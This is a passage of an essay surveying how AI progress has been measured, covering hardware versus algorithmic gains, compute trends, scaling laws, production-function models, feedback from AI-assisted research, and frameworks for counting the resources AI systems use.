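The economist Robin Hanson raised a more damaging objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought a lack of computing power was holding those fields back. These researchers had instead chosen fields where programs seemed to lack knowledge and faster chips wouldn't necessarily help. Hanson also asked why, if hardware sets the pace, the field shouldn't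 fire most of its researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

In Moravec's model, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers, each with a computer a hundred times as expensive, would have it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He in effect accepted that researchers also have to find the algorithms, and his forecast included no estimate of how long that would take.

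### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace looked for such an estimate in the history of algorithms. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was concerned with how quickly an AI might improve once it could do AI research. She collected records from six areas where people had measured progress:

- **Boolean satisfiability.** Programs look for true and false values that make a logical formula true. Performance in recent contests had improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year.
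- **Games.** Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone, the unit of Go handicaps, over three.
- **Factoring.** Programs break a large number into its prime factors. The record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year.
- **Physics simulations.** These covered processes such as nuclear fusion.
- **Operations research.** Programs search for the best plan or schedule. Some had doubled in speed every year.
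- **Machine learning.** The tasks included transcription, translation and vision, and most showed smaller and smaller gains in percentage accuracy.

Grace usually had a record of overall progress and a rough idea of how fast hardware had improved. She subtracted the hardware's contribution and attributed the rest to algorithms. In a few cases she could compare old and new programs on the same machine, which is a cleaner method. For example, a 2006 version of the chess program Rybka rated about 200 points below a later version on equivalent hardware, so better software must have caused that gain. Running the same programs on faster hardware measures the hardware's contribution instead. When the Swedish rating list moved its programs to faster computers in 2008, they gained an average of 120 points.

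Speedups from better algorithms and better hardware multiply, as in linear programming, a branch of operations research. A furniture factory can use linear programming to decide how many tables and chairs to make from a limited supply of wood and labour. According to figures Grace cites from the mathematician Robert Bixby, by about 2004 better algorithms had made one type of linear programming problem 3,300 times as fast to solve, and better machines had made it 1,600 times as fast. Together, these gains made it about 5.3 million times as fast, so a problem that once took two months would take about a second.

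Because the two factors multiply, it is fairer to compare them in doublings. The algorithm factor of 3,300 is about 11.7 doublings and the hardware factor of 1,600 is about 10.6, so algorithms contributed about 110 per cent as much as hardware. Bixby reported little further gain from algorithms after 2004.

Across the areas where she could compare the two, Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware. If faster machines supplied ten doublings of performance, better algorithms supplied another five to ten. She judged the two contributions roughly equal in chess, Go and physics simulation. She could not separate them for factoring, because the computing time used to set the record had also risen about ten-thousand-fold since 1990.

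### How far to trust the 50 to 100 per cent

Grace called her report a collection of first glances and worried most about selection bias, because people tend to publish histories of problems on which progress has been fast. One satisfiability problem in her data took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, but the researcher who compiled that record had chosen examples to illustrate rapid progress. The contests, whose organisers picked problems beforehand, showed gains of only 5 to 15 per cent a year.

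Some physics examples had the same weakness. One report that Grace cites, which was arguing for investment in simulation, claims that between 1970 and 1995 faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials a thousandfold and better algorithms sped them up another ten-million-fold. In 2010, a council of scientists that advises the US president made a similarly bold claim, quoted in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Grace's range is much more modest.

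Brundage adopted the range when he proposed modeling AI progress from several inputs. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, list Grace's report among earlier measurements of particular algorithms. They found much of the existing evidence too thin or too narrow, and drew on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers for a broader survey. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, warns that her findings date from 2013 and that machine learning has since sped up.

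Machine learning was also where her method worked least well. In October 2012 a team led by Geoffrey Hinton won a photograph-labelling contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for other entrants. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, told one of Grace's colleagues that the team's method was old. The team had written very fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), trained on a large dataset and spent eight months trying out tricks. Hardware, data and algorithms all contributed, and no one can say how much of the ten-point difference came from each. The winning program, AlexNet, became the starting point for two later studies, one of compute and one of algorithms.

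### The compute behind the largest models

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, measured only the hardware side. Their sample ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program of 2017. They included results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute.

"AI and Compute" measured training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second for a day. Where possible, the analysis counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of training, assuming the chips ran at about a third of their maximum speed. The two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet. The estimates were meant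 to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

"AI and Compute" reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000 times. Moore's law, the observation that chips double in capacity about every two years, would have given only a sevenfold increase. An addendum reported that compute had followed Moore's law from 1959 to 2012. Moravec's practice of extrapolating hardware prices therefore suited most of the field's history but not the years after 2012.

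Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of such growth. If they account for the sevenfold increase, other causes account for a further increase of about 43,000-fold. OpenAI acknowledged that specialised chips had helped, but attributed the trend mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A company can increase its spending tenfold a few times, but not indefinitely. Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the growth would reach physical and financial limits within the decade.

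Greg Brockman of OpenAI used the trend to argue that human-level AI might be near. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel replied that the data could easily support the opposite conclusion. In the version on the AI Impacts site, he compared AI to the drug industry, where research spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady. If each advance in AI needs many times the compute of the last one, a slowdown in spending would also slow the advances.

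Later estimates of compute growth are lower. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, cite a study that found compute doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. For a separate group of very large models that began in late 2015, it doubled every 10 months. A 2024 estimate puts growth in the compute used for notable models at 4.1 times a year, which is also a doubling about every 6 months. These studies cover different years and models than OpenAI's did, so the change from 3.4 months to 6 is not in itself evidence of a slowdown.

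### The same result for less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured progress in algorithms by how much compute later programs needed to match AlexNet's performance. By 2019, the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. Moore's law would have made the same amount of compute about 11 times cheaper over those seven years, so better algorithms had reduced the cost of reaching AlexNet's performance more than better chips had.

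Holding performance fixed makes the comparison clean because every program has to do the same job. It also removes much of the subtraction in Grace's method, because the number of operations doesn't depend on the machine's speed. OpenAI's post about the study suggested that policymakers could use such measurements to judge how the cost of deploying AI would change. But AlexNet's level of performance had become easy to reach by 2019, and the algorithms that save the most compute at that level may not save the most in the largest models.

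### Splitting one gain in two

Effective compute combines the two kinds of measurement by multiplying the compute a team used by the efficiency of its algorithm. Suppose training a translation program took 1,000 units of compute in 2020, and by 2024 a better algorithm could produce equally good translations with 100 units. The new algorithm is 10 times as efficient, so if the team trains the new program on 5,000 units, its effective compute is 50,000 of the old units. That is 50 times as much as in 2020, because the team used 5 times as much compute with an algorithm 10 times as efficient.

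This works only if the new algorithm is 10 times as efficient at every scale. Some algorithms save nothing in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, as in this invented example:

| Compute the old algorithm needs | Compute the new algorithm needs for the same result | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1× |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10× |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100× |

A team that used to train the old algorithm on 100 units of compute now trains the new one on 10,000. It gets the result the old algorithm would have achieved with 1,000,000 units, so its effective compute has grown 10,000-fold. If the team added compute first and then changed algorithms, each step contributed a factor of 100. If it changed algorithms first, the new algorithm gave no gain at 100 units, and the extra compute contributed the full factor of 10,000. The final result is the same in either order, so the data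 cannot determine the algorithm's share.

### A factor of 22,000 for language models

Most of the recent estimates concern language models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year and about 22,000-fold in total. Over about the same decade, the compute used for training grew roughly ten-million-fold.

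Measured in doublings, the gain from algorithms was therefore about 60 per cent as large as the gain from compute, which is within Grace's range. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Grace compared algorithms mostly with faster machines, while the seven orders of magnitude of growth in compute also include a large rise in spending. Moore's law alone would have increased compute by a factor of about 32 in ten years, and algorithms contributed nearly three times as many doublings as that. Whether algorithms matter more than hardware therefore depends on whether hardware gains include only better chips or also the purchase of more chips.

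Whitfill (2025) objected that the newer, more efficient models in such data also tend to be larger. If efficiency rises with size, an estimate that ignores this attributes some of the effect of size to the passage of time. Correcting for it might reduce the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten.

### Taking the improvements apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They used small versions of the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

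The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Allowing for untested improvements, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76 times, which is still only about 1/290 of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then repeated the comparison at different sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They fitted curves to these results and extended them to the compute that large models used in 2023, which gave an advantage of 352 times.

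Another improvement that helps mainly in large training runs is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The rule researchers recommended in 2020 increased text too slowly as models grew. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 corrected this by increasing both at the same rate. The two rules are almost equally efficient in small runs, but in large ones the correction had improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All other improvements together contributed a factor of about 2.6.

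Together these come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, which is a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the doublings in that gain. Teams with little compute have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that better algorithms may have given a factor of only 20 in small training runs, less than Moore's law gives in a decade.

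The 352 figure depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, far fewer than the large models of 2023, and the effect of a small error in the curve's slope grows with every extra order of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The Transformer's advantage did grow with model size within the tested range, but how large it would be at 2023 scale is much less certain.

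Gundlach and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown, but not Grace, as an earlier measurement of the same kind. Their paper gives a new reason to doubt the method they all share. Compute budgets have grown steadily, so an algorithm whose advantage rises with compute will seem to improve every year even if nobody changes it. Estimates that attribute algorithmic progress to the passage of time may therefore be measuring increased spending on compute.

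### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Labelling photographs as well as AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× |
| The 2024 language-model paper | Language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.8× |
| Whitfill's correction | The same models | about 2,000× | about 2× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | LSTM to modern Transformer, 2012–2023 | 3,360× | 2.1× |
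| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | The same, plus estimates for data and other improvements | 76× | 1.5× |

The 2.8 comes from the 2024 paper, and the other yearly rates spread each total evenly over the period. Small differences in these rates compound, so over eleven years a yearly rate of about 1.5 produces a total of 76, while a rate of about 2.1 produces 3,360.

Much of the disagreement is about scale, and some is about which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which saves compute by using only part of its network for each word. Compared with an LSTM, these models seem to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year as they grow. But they are twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size, so their yearly gain over it is zero. Both rates are correct, but the gain over current models is more useful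 for predicting the next few years.

The estimates also differ in what they count as algorithm gains. None of those in the table includes the change to reasoning models, which Ho and Berg (2025) put at the equivalent of 10 times more training compute, though reasoning models cost more to run. Whether to count better training data is also disputed. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their 3,360 figure. They cite a large comparison by Li and others (2024), in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The latest version of their paper also cites Patel and Han's September 2026 essay *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If that essay is right, the omission is serious.

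Ho and colleagues made another estimate in 2025, using the capability scale behind Epoch's index instead of performance on one text-prediction test. Their figures were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), on AI that speeds up its own development, draws on this research. Its central estimate implies that the index rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72).

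That figure allows a rough calculation much like Grace's. The index has been rising about 14 points a year, which would require effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(14/6.5), or about 8.6, each year. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, algorithms and everything else account for the remaining factor of 2.1. If compute grows by a factor of 5 instead, the remainder falls to 1.7. If compute grows by 4.1 but the index rises 15 points a year, the remainder is about 2.5. Because the remainder varies this much with the inputs, and also includes data and reasoning, its match with Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1 is weak confirmation.

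The calculation also treats a tenfold better algorithm as equivalent to ten times the compute, whatever the size of the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges this weakness in its own estimate, cites Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against the assumption, and recommends measuring efficiency at several scales. Gundlach and colleagues add that if the best algorithms help only in large training runs, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress too, and researchers who test ideas only on small models may discard some good ones.

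## Modeling progress from hardware, data and human effort

Dividing progress between hardware and algorithms leaves out training data and the people who find the algorithms. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, wanted a model that would use hardware, data and human effort as separate inputs to explain how fast AI improves. *Modeling Progress in AI*, which he posted in December 2015 and presented in 2016, describes the parts such a model would need. The paper has no equations or data of its own, and its only estimate of progress is Grace's range for the contribution of algorithms.

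### Static tests and a single endpoint

Brundage considered existing evaluation static because a benchmark measures how well a system performs at one point in time, but not how fast performance is improving. Benchmark designers also rarely asked how benchmarks related to one another or what made scores rise. Brundage wanted models of progress to include time, or some measure of effort, as a variable, as studies of other technologies do.

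Forecasters usually asked when "human-level AI" would arrive. Brundage objected that AI already far exceeded people in some areas, which makes a single human level a poor landmark. It is also a poor guide to many practical questions. A program that can only read invoices, but does so as well as a clerk, could put the clerk out of work while being far from human-level AI.

He thought a model could be useful without predicting dates. A plausible order in which tasks will become easy to automate would help the public and policymakers, and writing a model down exposes its assumptions to criticism. He also noted that quantitative technology forecasts had generally done better than qualitative ones, and that model-based forecasts of AI had done better than intuitive ones.

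### Four links between hardware and software

Brundage described four ways in which hardware and software affect each other:

- Faster hardware raises the level of performance that an existing algorithm can reach. For example, a neural network can have more connections and train on more data in the same time.
- New software lets a system use more hardware at once. He cites DistBelief, which spreads the training of one network over a large cluster of computers.
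- Better software on the same hardware, or faster hardware with the same software, lets a system do a task equally well in less time.
- Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, so they find better algorithms sooner.

The last link makes it hard to separate the two contributions. Suppose a laboratory buys faster computers, tests 100 ideas a month instead of 10, and finds an algorithm that halves the cost of training. Grace's method would attribute the whole saving to algorithms, although the laboratory might not have found the algorithm without the computers.

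Later figures suggest that this link is strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

### Help and effort

Brundage describes multiple "states of the art" that differ in hardware, data and human help. In 2018, he and several colleagues expanded this idea into a longer list of resources.

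In Brundage's model, human help given to a particular system counts against its result. Suppose two programs sort X-rays equally well, but a graduate student spent three months adjusting the first, while a nurse with no training in AI set up the second in an afternoon. Brundage would say that the second represents more progress. His own example was DeepMind's Atari program, which learned many games without anyone changing its settings for each one or pointing out what to look for on the screen. The comparison holds only if everything else is equal. People working with a machine may achieve more than either could alone, and Brundage didn't mean to discourage that.

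The other kind of human work is research, which causes progress because people invent the algorithms. Brundage suggested measuring this effort in research years adjusted for quality, so that a year's work by a strong researcher counts for more than a year by a weak one. Studies of clean energy had used funding instead. Either measure could then be compared with the historical rate of progress.

In practice the two kinds of work overlap. The student's three months of adjustments might help only one program, or might teach the student something that improves every later program. A model that counted the same hours as both kinds of work would discount the result because of them and also treat them as a cause of it.

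### How sub-fields combine

Progress in separate sub-fields doesn't guarantee progress on systems that combine capabilities from several of them. Brundage borrowed his hierarchy of tasks, abilities and general intelligence from Hernández-Orallo, but the hierarchy doesn't show how hard it is to build one system with many abilities. He turned to Han van der Maas and colleagues' 2006 theory of human intelligence to address that question.

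Instead of a general factor, *g*, Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that growth in one ability promotes growth in others. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, reads more, and so learns more words and more facts to reason with. After some years the child is good at all of these things without a single underlying cause.

Brundage suggested representing the sub-fields of AI in the same way, with positive links where one ability improves another and negative links where combining them makes each worse. For example, a robot that understands speech might learn the names of objects faster because it can also see them. But if its speech and vision programs compete for the same memory, it might hear and see less well than two machines that each did one task. With estimates of the links, a forecaster could predict both how fast each part would improve and how hard the parts would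 be to combine. Brundage had no such estimates, and they can't be taken from van der Maas's theory, which concerns how abilities develop in one person rather than how engineered parts affect each other.

### Questions about jobs

Combining abilities in one machine matters most in economics, because many jobs are what the economist David Autor called bundles of tasks. A waiter, for example, carries food and chats to customers, so one machine that carries plates and another that makes conversation can't together replace a waiter.

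Brundage also advised economists to look at the worst case. A machine may beat people almost every time and still fail in a way that no person would. Suppose a delivery robot saves a company $2 a trip but once in 10,000 trips causes an accident that costs $50,000. The accidents cost $5 a trip on average, so the company loses $3 a trip even though 99.99 per cent of trips have no accident.

Demand was the other neglected question. Researchers study what machines can do, but rarely which ones customers will accept, at what price and with what reliability. He recommended surveys and experiments to find out. He also listed the cost of robot parts, the supply of training data in each occupation, and the expert time needed to adapt a system to each new workplace.

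### A production function, worked once

The simplest way to put Brundage's inputs into numbers is a production function, a formula that relates what goes into a process to what comes out. The best-known kind is the Cobb-Douglas function, which dates from 1928:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

For AI, Y is the amount of progress in a year, K is compute, L is the number of researchers, and A is productivity, which covers everything else. The exponent α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means compute matters more and researchers matter less.

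Douglas and Verstyuk set α, the exponent on compute, at 0.2. They reasoned that if managers divide spending well between machines and staff, the share that goes to staff equals the exponent on labor. In the American research and development industry, about 80 per cent of the value firms add goes to pay, which leaves 0.2 for compute. The equivalent figure for the whole American economy is about 0.45.

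If a laboratory quadruples its compute and doubles its researchers, the compute multiplies output by 4^0.2, or 1.32, and the researchers multiply it by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Together they multiply output by 2.3. Doubling output with compute alone would take 32 times as much compute, since 32^0.2 = 2. Under Moore's law, compute grows that much in ten years, and Douglas and Verstyuk found that the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years.

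The formula assumes that compute can always replace people. Under it, a laboratory that lost half its researchers could make up for them with 16 times the compute. But if every experiment needs a person to design it and understand the result, no amount of compute would be enough. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well compute replaces researchers, but their results were inconclusive.

The data are also only loose measures of the formula's terms. Douglas and Verstyuk based L on the number of Americans who worked as computer scientists or systems analysts, and K on investment in computers of every kind. This would distort the results unless AI's share of the totals stayed constant. They point out that Nvidia, whose chips most AI researchers use, earned the equivalent of 3 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022, so AI's share has probably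 risen.

The choice of Y matters too. The number of papers doubled every ten years, but an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset doubled every two and a half to three years. They report a reasonable fit over five decades. Any two quantities that rise steadily will fit each other fairly well, but their result is more credible because they took α from payroll statistics and didn't adjust it to match the results.

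### What more data buys

The production function has no place for data, which Brundage had wanted to include. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured its effect at the Chinese internet company Baidu. They found that error falls along a power law:

error = a · m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant, and β is a negative number that determines how quickly the error falls. The researchers took strong existing systems in four fields and trained them on portions of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last. For each portion, they searched for the best network size. The work used about 50 years of graphics processor time.

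The last two columns below follow from their exponents.

| Field | Exponent β | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 4.5% | about 36,000× |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 8.5% | about 225× |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 19% | about 10× |
| Labelling photographs | −0.309 | 19% | about 9× |

These rows aren't strictly comparable, because the fields measure error differently, and the choice of measure changes the exponent even within one field. When Hestness and colleagues let the photograph program make five guesses per picture instead of one, β went from −0.309 to −0.488, and halving the error took about 4 times the data instead of 9.

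The law also has limits when data is very scarce or very plentiful. With fewer than about 25 photographs of each kind of object, the networks did little better than guessing. With enough data, error should stop falling, partly because some of the labels are wrong. The researchers saw error level off only in toy problems, so they could not tell how far real tasks were from that limit.

Better designs lowered the error but didn't seem to change the exponent β. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost the same β, so Hestness and colleagues suggested that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones. That conclusion looks less safe now, because none of their language models was a Transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale. A follow-up, *Beyond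 Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), used the curves to estimate how much data a target accuracy would require, and found that language tasks needed the most.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published similar laws for language models that covered compute and model size as well as data. Douglas and Verstyuk explain how the exponents on data and compute are related. Training compute is roughly the number of examples multiplied by the size of the model. If the exponent on data is 0.2 and the model grows in step with the data, doubling both takes four times the compute and reduces error by a factor of 2^0.2. Since 2^0.2 equals 4^0.1, the exponent on compute is 0.1, half the exponent on data.

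Most published exponents on compute lie between 0.05 and 0.15, not far from the production function's 0.2. Douglas and Verstyuk regard this as further evidence for their formula, but they grant that the two exponents describe different things. A scaling law predicts how one kind of model performs on one task as compute increases, while the production function covers a whole field, including researchers' new designs. They also mention a study of game-playing programs with an exponent of 0.6, so the agreement depends on which tasks are compared. Their work grew out of economics and the scaling laws, and they don't cite Brundage.

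### Few models and one survey

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* that modeling AI progress "has seen few efforts". They cited Brundage's paper as one example and called for models with several inputs, like the one he had described. Their other examples were simple extrapolations, such as OpenAI's trend in compute.

Experts suggested research questions and then rated them from 1 to 5. The question of how to model AI progress scored 3.76 for importance and 3.21 for feasibility, both slightly below average, but only nine people rated it. One proposal, small enough to try at once, was to predict scores on a language benchmark from the sizes of the largest model and the largest cleaned dataset.

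Another approach was to ask AI researchers which inputs had mattered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in the autumn of 2023. Respondents were asked to estimate how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade if only half as much of some input had been available. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of compute, work on larger and more accessible datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

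On average, respondents thought the falling cost of compute had mattered most, and researcher effort and algorithms least. But the differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues took the answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing explains most of the progress.

The production function gives the opposite ranking, with researchers mattering more than compute. Halving the number of researchers would leave 0.5^0.8, or 57 per cent, of the output. For compute, the survey asked people to imagine halving the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale, so a 32-fold fall over ten years would become a 5.7-fold one. That would leave about 71 per cent of the output.

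The survey is weak evidence against the formula. Far more people than expected answered 0 or 100 per cent, and Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question. The inputs also overlap, because funding pays for researchers and compute, and researchers produce the algorithms. Someone who imagines half the funding is probably imagining half of several other inputs too.

### When AI systems do the research

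Brundage assumed that people would cause AI progress for the foreseeable future. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how that changed at one company. Staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then used chatbots to write short pieces of it, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. Research effort now depends partly on AI, so progress in AI affects further progress.

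*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, models the resulting loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. Whether progress would speed up without any extra staff or compute depends on three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for each 1 per cent of extra research effort, which the group puts at 1 per cent, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year
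- how many points Epoch's capability index gains when algorithms become e times as efficient, which is 6.5 by their estimate, the same as for compute
- how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three is more than 1. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each point would have to add at least 15 per cent to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that it has added about 9 per cent.

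At 9 per cent, the product is about 0.59. If a laboratory's staff find an algorithm that is 10 per cent more efficient, the resulting, more capable AI helps them find roughly another 6 per cent, then 3 or 4 per cent, and so on, until the gains level off at a total of about 24 per cent. At 15 per cent, each round would be about as large as the last. The group expects the 9 per cent to rise and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

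The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates of that speed, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Algorithms improve each year by | Return to research | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Gundlach and colleagues' large models, as the group reports them) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (the group's choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
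| 3.5× (a 2025 estimate that includes training after the first stage) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× (a 2026 estimate of the same kind) | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, 9 per cent would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. But if algorithms improved tenfold and compute grew about fourfold each year, the index would rise about 24 points a year under the same model, and it has been rising about 14. One of these numbers must be wrong, so the last estimate is poor evidence that the loop already sustains itself.

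Even a loop above the threshold could stall. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. It could cut that procedure's compute to almost nothing, but total compute would only halve before the gains stopped. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also distinguish narrow ability at improving algorithms from the broad ability that makes AI useful elsewhere, since the first could accelerate without the second. Brundage's warning about bundled jobs also applies to research, which is a bundle of tasks.

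*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also weighs the strength of the feedback against the rate at which research gets harder. In its model, fast progress doesn't prove that the self-improvement loop sustains itself, and the loop can become self-sustaining before anyone sees progress accelerate. Organisations that share their improvements could also reach that point together when none would alone, so a company that measures only its own loop might miss it.

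In a July note, METR (2026) explained why two of its researchers helped write Cunningham's paper. METR assesses the risks of advanced AI, so it needs to know how capable systems will become and whether their progress will accelerate. Brundage had complained ten years earlier that evaluators left this question out.

### Putting a price on research effort

Research effort remains the hardest input to measure. The Decoder reports METR's attempt to measure it using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. Interviews with two of the most active contributors and a separate estimate by an AI model suggested that each 1 per cent speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Contributors spent most of that time on ideas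 that failed.

A 33-fold speedup is about 350 successive gains of 1 per cent, so at that rate it would have taken about 5,600 hours, or three years' work for one person. The early gains probably took less work, and METR calls its figure very uncertain. Still, this is the kind of measure Brundage meant by research years. METR also tested six AI models, with a budget of up to $10,000 each, on improving an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

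Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. If a researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, based on METR's rate of $150 an hour, agents account for about a third of the combined cost of researcher and agents, and a smaller share once the compute for experiments is included.

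That share matters because Cunningham and colleagues give a second way to calculate what each point on the index adds to research effort. They multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a number for how far a better model can stand in for more copies of the old one. Older studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on AI researchers if the number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15. Even the estimated 9 per cent would require a share of 30 to 60 per cent, but Cunningham and colleagues assume that the share is still low. This conflict may arise because the 9 per cent is too high, the older studies are out of date, or laboratories already spend more on AI researchers than outsiders suppose.

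No laboratory has published the share. Cunningham and colleagues ask for it, along with spending on staff and on compute for experiments. As an easier test, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The answers would indicate how well compute can replace people, a question on which Whitfill and Wu's study was inconclusive.

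## Counting the full cost of an AI system

No laboratory publishes what share of its research budget goes to AI researchers, and outsiders can't see many other costs either. Most AI papers report a score but little about what the team spent to reach it. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) proposed reporting these costs alongside the score. Two of the six researchers, Hernández-Orallo and Brundage, had already argued that human help should count against a system's result.

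They worried that if a field rewarded only record scores, researchers would put too much effort into setting records and too little into systems that need less data, run on less compute or handle several kinds of problem.

### Eight resources

The framework names eight resources that AI systems often need. The examples below come from *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, a 2022 revision of the paper.

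| Resource | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples, measurements, queries | A self-driving car needs live traffic information |
| Knowledge | Rules, constraints and preferences that people supply | A spam filter needs to know how bad it is to lose a real email |
| Software | The main algorithm and all the programs it relies on | A planning program calls a separate program that solves logical formulas |
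| Hardware | Computers, sensors, motors, batteries | A drone may need a 3D radar instead of a camera |
| Manipulation | Help from people | Someone recalibrates a robot by hand |
| Computation | Processor time | A simple classifier compares each new case with every stored one |
| Network | Communication | A delivery service has to keep all its drones online |
| Time | Waiting that extra staff can't shorten | A digital assistant needs weeks of data to find weekly patterns |

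The revision adds energy and load, meaning the size of the model. It leaves out fairness, privacy and transparency because the list includes only resources that add to the cost of building or running the system.

One resource can often replace another, and the categories are loosely defined. Labelling 10,000 photographs is manual work, but the framework would probably count the result as data. Teaching a robot a movement would count as manipulation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues see no problem in this as long as every cost is counted somewhere. This works for a total, but it makes comparisons less reliable, because two teams that file the same week of labelling under different headings will seem to have needed different resources.

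### What a system is worth to one user

To get from eight costs to one number, the framework uses a utility function, which expresses how much a particular user gains from a system. In its simplest form it is benefit minus costs:

U = B(ψ) − Σ Cₓ(rₓ)

Here ψ (psi) is the system's performance, and B(ψ) is the benefit the user gets from it. The system uses an amount rₓ of resource x, Cₓ converts that amount into a cost, and the sum runs over the eight resources.

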